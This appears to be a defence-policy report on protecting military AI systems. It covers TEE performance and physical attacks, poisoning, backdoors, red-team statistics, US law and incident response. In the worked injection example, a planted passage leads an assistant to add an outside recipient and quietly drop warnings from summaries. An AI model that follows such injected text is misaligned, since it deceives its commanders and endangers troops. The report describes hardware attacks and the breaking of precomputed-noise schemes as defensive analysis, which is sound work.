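| Yin and Wang | B300, answering | Output 13–27% lower |

Wang and colleagues give their own output losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed. Calculated this way, the percentages show how much extra capacity would restore the original output, which a planner also needs to know. The team suggests reserving 15% to 25% more capacity. They ran their server with Secure Boot off, which shouldn't change the speed much but means they didn't measure a fully secured installation. Most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so small differences in them mean little.

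The performance loss from confidential computing ranges from 1% to 39% on the same type of GPU, mostly because of software settings. It also depends on the type of work. System A reads long reports and writes short summaries, which is one of the patterns with higher losses when several GPUs share a model. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for answers of 2,048. With short answers on four GPUs, the loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as the input lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With another model, dividing the work differently among the GPUs reduced the loss at the longest input to 1.9%.

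Faster chips may make the problem worse. Yin and Wang found that similar software lost about 10% of its performance on a cheaper Nvidia GPU and 26% on the B300, because the B300 does arithmetic faster but its data transfers are no quicker. Starting up also takes longer. One large model took 287 seconds to load in protected mode with the standard program, and 8.4 seconds with a program designed for that mode. That difference would matter to a headquarters restarting its systems after a power loss.

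The overhead of protection has fallen the most for training. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that each training step on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with protection. On the B200, the overhead is down to 10–13%, and much of that fall is probably because the B200 encrypts traffic on the direct links between GPUs. A headquarters could therefore fine-tune System A on secret documents inside a TEE without a severe delay.

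It could also do without a protected GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran language models entirely on Intel processors and found that turning on the processors' protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by up to 20%. It slowed a complete retrieval system, including its document database, by about 7%. A GPU would still be much faster for a large model, but a small assistant that only a few officers use might run well enough without one.

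### What an attacker can reach

| Attacker's access | What a TEE can do |
|---|---|
| Can only write text that the model reads | Nothing against the injected text |
| Administrator rights, but no way to touch the server | Protect the weights and data, unless the processor or its firmware has a flaw |
| A few minutes inside the case | Delay the attacker, but current server designs can fail |
| A captured server and plenty of time | Little that a defender should rely on |

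TEEs mainly defend against hostile administrators, and researchers keep finding flaws even in that defence. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. Anyone with that secret can forge attestation reports that appear to come from the chip. AMD's security notice *TDXRay* discusses a tool that lets the server's owner trace which parts of memory an Intel TDX machine uses, without reading the contents. AMD considers this kind of leak known and doesn't claim that SEV-SNP prevents it.

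The three best-known physical attacks, all from 2025, use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes WireTap and Battering RAM as attacks on servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap reads the encrypted traffic and looks for repeated values. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location, so the attacker can reach data through the wrong address. The third attack, also called TEE.fail, extends WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers.

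Chuang and colleagues built the interposer for their TEE.fail attack for less than $1,000. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign valid reports for software running with no protection. They also presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. A fresh challenge doesn't stop someone who holds the signing key, because that person can sign a new report for each challenge.

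According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must also control the server's operating system, but the attack takes only three minutes. That is less than the five minutes the SL5 draft standard gives guards to respond to an alarm. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory by October 2025. Defenders should look for an opened case, a moved memory module or an unexplained shutdown.

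The manufacturers don't plan to fix the weakness in current products. Intel replied that the research didn't change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on the technique behind Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues also report that Intel believes it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update.

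This position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where the operator is responsible for keeping strangers away from the machines. It fails when the customer doesn't trust the operator, or when the enemy has captured the server. A captor has the access that the manufacturers exclude, and can also choose when to run the machine and for how long.

One captured server can endanger others that the enemy never touches. With the captured server's attestation key, an enemy could request the model weights from the key server from anywhere and pass every check. The best available remedy is to have the key server accept only listed processors that its owner keeps in secure places. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their own machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to prove that a machine is in a trusted data centre. A headquarters must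 remove a lost server from the list at once. The list does not protect against undetected tampering with a listed server by an insider.

### Schemes that protect only part of a model

Some devices have a TEE on their main processor but no protected GPU. Designers have tried to use both by letting the unprotected GPU do the heavy multiplication on disguised data. Suppose the TEE needs to multiply a list of numbers, a, by a block of weights, W. It adds a secret random list, m, and sends the sum to the GPU, which returns:

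(a + m) × W = a × W + m × W

The TEE subtracts m × W to recover the result. But computing m × W for a new random list takes as much work as the original multiplication, so using the GPU would save the TEE nothing. Practical schemes therefore prepare a small set of random lists and their products in advance, then mix them in new proportions each time.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that this shortcut breaks the protection. Suppose the scheme has to hide two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and has prepared only the list (1, 2). Every disguise is then a multiple of that list, so the GPU receives a₁ + c and a₂ + 2c, where c changes each time. Doubling the first number and subtracting the second cancels c and leaves 2a₁ − a₂. Real schemes use more prepared lists, but far fewer than the thousands of numbers they have to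 hide, so an attacker who collects enough disguised data can find the pattern and remove it.

In tests, the attack recovered the secrets of one layer of a model with 8 billion weights in about 6 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack also worked against models with up to 405 billion weights. A variation defeated schemes in which the TEE mixes in questions with known answers to check the GPU's results, so an attacker could alter those results without detection.

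Saini and colleagues assumed that the TEE itself worked perfectly. The flaw is that these schemes reuse secret numbers. It doesn't affect a GPU that runs entirely in protected mode, because no disguised data leaves the protected area. The flaw matters for equipment like System B, whose small computer may not have a protected GPU. Its developers should reject a partial scheme that relies on prepared random lists. If the recogniser is small enough, they could run all of it inside the processor's TEE, though this wouldn't protect it from a captor with the tools to attack the chip.

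### Which military uses make sense

The tests and attacks above used commercial servers. Armed forces that buy the same processors should expect similar speeds and the same flaws. The main difference is physical access to the machines, which varies more between military sites than between commercial data centres.

Confidential computing best fits rented data centres, where the main threat is an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, and the building already has guards. The headquarters should run the key server itself, on its own premises, so that the data centre's operator never holds the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, when available, for model weights that need RAND's two highest security levels. However, RAND also requires the TEE to include protection against physical attack, which SEV-SNP and TDX don't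 guarantee, so having a TEE isn't enough for a buyer to claim those levels.

A supplier's weights on government machines are a harder case, because the TEE mainly protects the supplier from its customer. This can still benefit the headquarters, since a supplier may agree to install a model locally only if the customer can't copy it. But the headquarters then can't scan the weights for backdoors, and a supplier that controls the key server can withdraw the model at the next restart. Before accepting, the headquarters should have an independent laboratory examine the weights and record their hash, which attestation can later confirm. It should also require the key server to be on government premises and run under agreed rules. The supplier has to accept that the government could attack the hardware, and rely mainly on the contract for protection.

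Allies who share a model can each check that the agreed software is running before they send it anything secret. They could also divide the key so that it works only when all of them have contributed:

weights' key = share 1 ⊕ share 2 ⊕ share 3

The symbol ⊕ means combining the shares bit by bit, so that any two of them reveal nothing about the key. Each country releases its share only after its own attestation check. The drawback is that any country can stop the model from starting, and every country must approve each firmware update. The country that hosts the server also has physical access to it, so the allies should guard the room jointly or keep their most sensitive reports out of the system.

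Confidential computing helps least at forward bases, where a server may need to contact a distant key server every time it restarts and the enemy may be jamming the link. Storing the key on site removes the need for the link, but an enemy who captures the base could then find the key. A TEE would still stop a contractor with administrator rights from copying the weights, so it is worth turning on if the software supports it. But the commander should plan as if the enemy will read everything on a captured server, and so keep only a small model and recent reports there.

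## Deciding whether the system is fit to use, and responding to an attack

Before a unit uses a military AI system, an official has to accept whatever risk remains despite the controls. A list of the attacks that each control covers helps the official make that decision and defend it later.

### Which controls cover which attacks

In this table, "prevents" and "detects" mean a control works in some cases but not all. A dash means the control has no effect on the attack.

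| Attack | Data checks | Backdoor scan | Filters and tool limits | Secure and measured boot, with a manifest | TEE with attestation | Guards, seals and key erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Prevents, detects | Detects | Prevents | – | – | – |
| Backdoored model from a supplier | – | Detects | Prevents | – | – | – |
| Injected instruction | – | – | Prevents, detects | – | – | – |
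| Swapped weights | – | – | Prevents | Prevents, detects | Prevents, detects | Prevents, detects |
| Stolen weights | – | – | – | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
| Altered firmware | – | – | – | Prevents, detects | Detects | Prevents, detects |
| Captured device | – | – | – | – | – | Prevents |

The hardware controls do not protect against the first three attacks. If a headquarters spent its whole budget on secure servers and guards, System A, the assistant, would still be open to the easiest attack, a hostile passage in an incoming report. Only filters and tool limits protect against such a passage, so if an administrator sets the permissions incorrectly, no other control makes up for the mistake.

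Tool limits help in four rows because a program that checks recipients blocks any message to a forbidden recipient, whatever made the model write it. They don't help with System B, the drone's image recogniser, which has no tools and whose mistakes go straight to the person watching the screen.

A commander who uses System A has to accept the risk that a summary is false or incomplete. A planted report, an injected instruction to leave something out, or a subtle backdoor can each cause this, and the summary will still look normal and go only to permitted readers. The commander can accept this risk for background reading but not for orders, by ruling that nobody moves people or supplies based on a summary alone.

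For System B, the commander has to accept that the enemy will eventually read the weights and may learn how to hide a vehicle from the recogniser. A unit can still use the drone to find vehicles for a person to examine, but it shouldn't use the drone to declare a road clear, because the recogniser may have missed a vehicle.

The written approval should name the version, the permitted uses, the tests that supported the decision, the fallback and an expiry date. New weights, new tools or a new source of documents should end the approval early, since each can open a route for attack that nobody has tested.

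### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose testers make 600 attempts to hijack System A and none succeeds. The true success rate, p, may still be above zero, because a rare event can fail to turn up in 600 tries. The usual way to express this is a 95% upper limit, the value of p at which 600 straight failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^600 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.5%

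If no attack succeeds in testing, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate. Testers therefore need about 3,000 attempts without a success to show a rate below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show one below 0.01%. One success in 600 attempts raises the limit from 0.5% to about 0.8%.

The calculation assumes independent trials. If the testers wrote 20 hostile passages and ran each one 30 times, the runs of a single passage will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 600 runs are equivalent to only 20 independent trials, and the upper limit is 14%. A test report should therefore give the number of different attacks as well as the number of runs.

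The limit also covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried. Suppose a tenth of real attacks use a technique that nobody tested, and half of those succeed. The overall rate is then:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.5%

Almost all of that risk comes from the untested technique, and another 10,000 runs of the old tests wouldn't reduce it. At this point, it is more useful to have testers invent new attacks after seeing the defences than to repeat the old tests. Backdoors are the extreme case, because a backdoored system will pass any number of tests that don't include the trigger.

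The same arithmetic helps in judging updates. If all 600 attempts failed against the old version of System A and three succeeded against the new one, the new version may be worse. But if the two versions were equally vulnerable, three successful attempts would all be against the new version about one time in eight. The headquarters should run more trials before it rejects an update that also fixes known flaws.

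### What military testers have done

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) programme in 2019. Its teams built Armory, a public test bed that runs many attacks against many defences under the same conditions, so new defences face attacks their inventors didn't choose. They also produced APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, taken from different distances and angles and in varying light. The patches were meant to make object detectors report things that weren't there. They often lost their effect outdoors, but some still worked, mainly when the designers had the detector's weights and occasionally when they didn't. An enemy who has read System B's weights would have the same advantage as the designers who had the detector's weights. However, APRICOT tests patches in everyday scenes,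 not poisoned models analysing overhead images of military vehicles.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which DARPA launched in 2025, is closer to what System B needs. It aims to set up a standing red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, with tools for poisoning, physical patches and model theft. The team is meant to try these tools in exercises on ground and air vehicles that carry AI. DARPA's public description gives no success rates, so a drone developer can copy the method but doesn't yet have results to learn from.

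In a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot that the Pentagon reported in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. They recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Without the number of attempts, nobody can turn that count into a rate, and it mixes security flaws with biased or poor answers. The pilot's most useful idea for a headquarters is to choose testers who know the work. A staff officer who has written situation reports for years will think of a plausible hostile report that a security specialist wouldn't.

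The FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing unless it first gives Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The law also orders a task force to create sandboxes for AI experiments, and it requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) says the framework is due by June 2027.

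Meanwhile, Pentagon leaders are pushing for speed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that barriers in testing and authorisation now count as "operational risks", according to the Pentagon's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A new team can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, so a testing rule that exists only in Pentagon policy may be easy to set aside. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, warns that the assessment framework could be less focused on safety than its legal text suggests. Lawfare also says that Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree about cybersecurity for AI, so rules on prompt injection and tampering may fare better than rules on safety in general.

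### The law for fiscal 2026

Two sections of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual US defence policy law, deal directly with attacks on AI. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025. The table compares the two sections, using the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025; *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025).

| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
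|---|---|---|
| What the Pentagon must produce | A department-wide AI security policy | A security framework, then contract rules based on it |
| Who has to comply | The Pentagon | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it |
| Poisoning | Not named, though supply chain attacks and corruption are | Named as a supply chain risk |
| Prompt injection | Named | Not named, though adversarial tampering is |
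| Hardware | No specific mention | Counterfeit parts and physical security, without particular measures |
| Deadlines | Policy by 16 June 2026, report to Congress by 31 August 2026 | None for the framework, progress update by 16 June 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's summary lists poisoning and counterfeit parts under section 1512, but the statute puts them in section 1513. A contractor that relied on the summary could look for its duties in the wrong section.

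Section 1512 also requires standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and training for staff. Section 1513 calls for the strictest protection for the most capable models, similar to that for national security systems. It also requires the Pentagon to weigh that protection against how much it would slow AI development, so the resulting protection could be weak.

There is no confirmation that the Pentagon has issued the section 1512 policy. In August 2026, three weeks before the second deadline, the Washington Examiner commentary *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report to Congress as still to come. The report goes to the armed services committees and the law doesn't require publication, so the lack of a public copy wouldn't prove that it was late.

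The section 1513 framework could take much longer. Under the law, it should build, as far as feasible, on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect sensitive data. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the certification scheme started with a law for fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon finalised it only in autumn 2025. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase, which was due to begin that November, and started a review to reduce the burden on companies. A headquarters buying System A now should write its security requirements into the contract, because it can't rely on a general rule to set them.

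A Pentagon instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, refers to an AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. This record serves the same purpose as an AI bill of materials, although the instruction isn't about assistants like System A. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also lists protection from unauthorised interference among its aims for national security AI, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. The memorandum replaced the Biden administration's memorandum and its accompanying guidance.

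### Proposals for reporting incidents

The House bill for fiscal 2027 would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The May 2026 text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, defines an incident broadly enough to include near misses, in which a system behaved in a way that could foreseeably have caused serious harm. The false report about the Chinese ship would probably count as an incident, even though officials stopped the boarding.

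Under the bill, the Pentagon would protect people who report in good faith, and investigators would get timely access to logs and model information. After an incident that needs a department-wide response, officials would have to confirm that any fixes in the corrective plan were in place before the system continued operating. The bill requires "prompt" reporting but doesn't set a number of hours, and it can't help with an attack that nobody notices.

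The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, with the reporting programme still in it, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. Congress was still negotiating the final version on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026), and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. The bill reuses the section numbers 1512 and 1513 for different provisions. Its section 1512 would aim to put new models on Pentagon platforms within 30 days of their public release, with adversarial testing and a supply-chain check. Automated tools could run thousands of attacks in that time, but a red team would have little chance to learn a new model's particular weaknesses.

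Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that a separate Senate bill would cover suppliers with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and vulnerabilities within seven days of finding them to be material. They would also have to disclose who can access the weights, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. A smaller company that trained System B's recogniser would probably fall below the threshold, but a buyer can put the same time limits in any contract without waiting for the bill to pass.

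Britain and NATO have taken a less detailed approach. The UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, is an internal directive on dependable AI that makes named senior officers responsible for the use of AI. The ministry can revise it without a vote in Parliament, so it is quicker to update and easier to relax than an American statute. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits allies to protecting AI from manipulation and sabotage, and one of its principles is that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each ally has to write its own procedure for applying that principle.

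### Noticing that something is wrong

Staff can recognise an unusual night only if they know what a usual one looks like. Suppose System A's sending program refuses about two drafts a week because somebody mistyped a recipient. If those mistakes are independent, three refusals in one night will happen by chance about once a year. An alarm set at three refusals would then cause about one needless response a year, which is reasonable. A single refusal should still start a response if nobody on the staff chose the recipient.

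System B produces no such signals, because a missed vehicle leaves no log entry. Analysts on the ground can watch a random sample of each week's video and count, by type, the vehicles the recogniser missed. A sudden rise for one type could be due to fog, a new camouflage pattern or poisoned training pictures. Running another developer's recogniser on the same video would help tell these causes apart, since poison in one model's training data needn't affect the other model.

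### A suspected injection in System A

In this example, the headquarters has followed the earlier advice, so the assistant only writes drafts and a separate program sends them to a fixed list of recipients. At 02:40 the program blocks a draft. The duty officer had asked for a summary of the border reports for the logistics cell, but the draft also names an outside address.

1. **Confirm the sign.** The officer checks that she didn't enter the address, and calls the administrators. She doesn't delete the address and send the draft again, because the rest of the summary may be false too.
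2. **Cut tool access.** The administrators switch off the sending program and the assistant's access to the archive. This takes minutes and is easy to reverse, so they don't wait for proof. They leave the server running, since a restart would erase evidence in its memory.
3. **Preserve logs and weights.** They copy the complete prompt, the retrieved reports, the draft and the tool log to storage that System A can't write to. They also save the weights, settings and system prompt, and compare their hashes with the manifest. Everything matches, so the stored files are the approved ones.
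4. **Switch to the fallback.** Staff read incoming reports themselves, starting with those from units in contact with the enemy. If 120 reports remain and each takes three minutes, that is six hours of work, or three hours for two officers.
5. **Find the route of entry.** On an isolated copy of the system, investigators rerun the prompt and leave out one report at a time. With every report present, the outside address appears in 14 of 20 runs. Without one allied report, it appears in none of 20, which puts the upper limit at 14%. The report contains a passage that a liaison officer had copied, unseen, from a public post.
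6. **Restore a known-good version.** The weights don't need replacing. The administrators search the archive for the same passage, find it in three more reports, and move all four to quarantine. They clear any notes that the assistant saved after reading them, and add the passage to the standard tests. The assistant goes back to writing drafts first, and they reconnect the sending program last.
7. **Review the decisions already influenced.** The stored prompts show that the passage was present for 31 summaries over two days. Staff compare each with the original reports and find that two left out a warning from a forward unit. They tell everyone who received those summaries, and the planners look again at a convoy route chosen on the second day.

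The refused draft did no damage, but the two omissions set off no alarm and could have led to deaths. If the headquarters had closed the incident after the fourth step, satisfied that the recipient list had worked, it would never have found the omissions. It can carry out the seventh step only because it kept complete prompts. If it had kept only the answers, it would have had to recheck every summary since the system went into service.

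Reviewers shouldn't ask System A to compare the summaries with the reports, because it would read the hostile passage again. The headquarters should also warn the ally whose report carried the passage, since the same post may have reached the ally's assistant. The headquarters can practise all of this with a harmless planted instruction and time how long it takes to cut tool access.

If the address had kept appearing after the investigators removed every report, they would have had to suspect the assistant's saved notes, its settings or the model itself.

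### Why poisoning is harder to date and to undo

An injection begins when the hostile passage first enters a prompt, but poisoning involves at least three dates. For example, someone might plant false documents in the staff archive in March, the headquarters might fine-tune System A on them in June, and the trigger might first appear in October. Every answer since June would then be open to doubt, but staff may notice nothing until October, and the March logs may be gone by then.

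The stored prompts are also less useful than in the injection case, where investigators could search for one passage. A trigger may be an ordinary place name that appears in thousands of genuine reports, so investigators can't tell which answers it affected until they identify it.

Once investigators know the trigger, they can find out when the model was poisoned by testing old versions. If every version since the poisoning has the backdoor, they can test the middle version, rule out the half that can't contain the first poisoned one, and repeat. Twelve monthly versions take at most four rounds, each with enough runs to make a clean result meaningful. Without the trigger, they can't date the poisoning this way, and the last "known-good" version may be called that only because nobody has seen it fail.

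Repeating the fine-tuning from the supplier's original weights takes System A out of service for longer than searching the archive would. If the poison came from the supplier, the headquarters must switch to a different model or keep the fallback running until the supplier delivers a repaired one.

While System B's developers retrain the recogniser, units can fly with it switched off and have people watch the video. The review covers past flights on which the drone marked nothing, because units may have treated those roads as clear. If the headquarters kept the video, analysts can run it through an independent recogniser to look for vehicles that the drone missed. They can't do this if the headquarters kept only the boxes that the original recogniser drew around vehicles.
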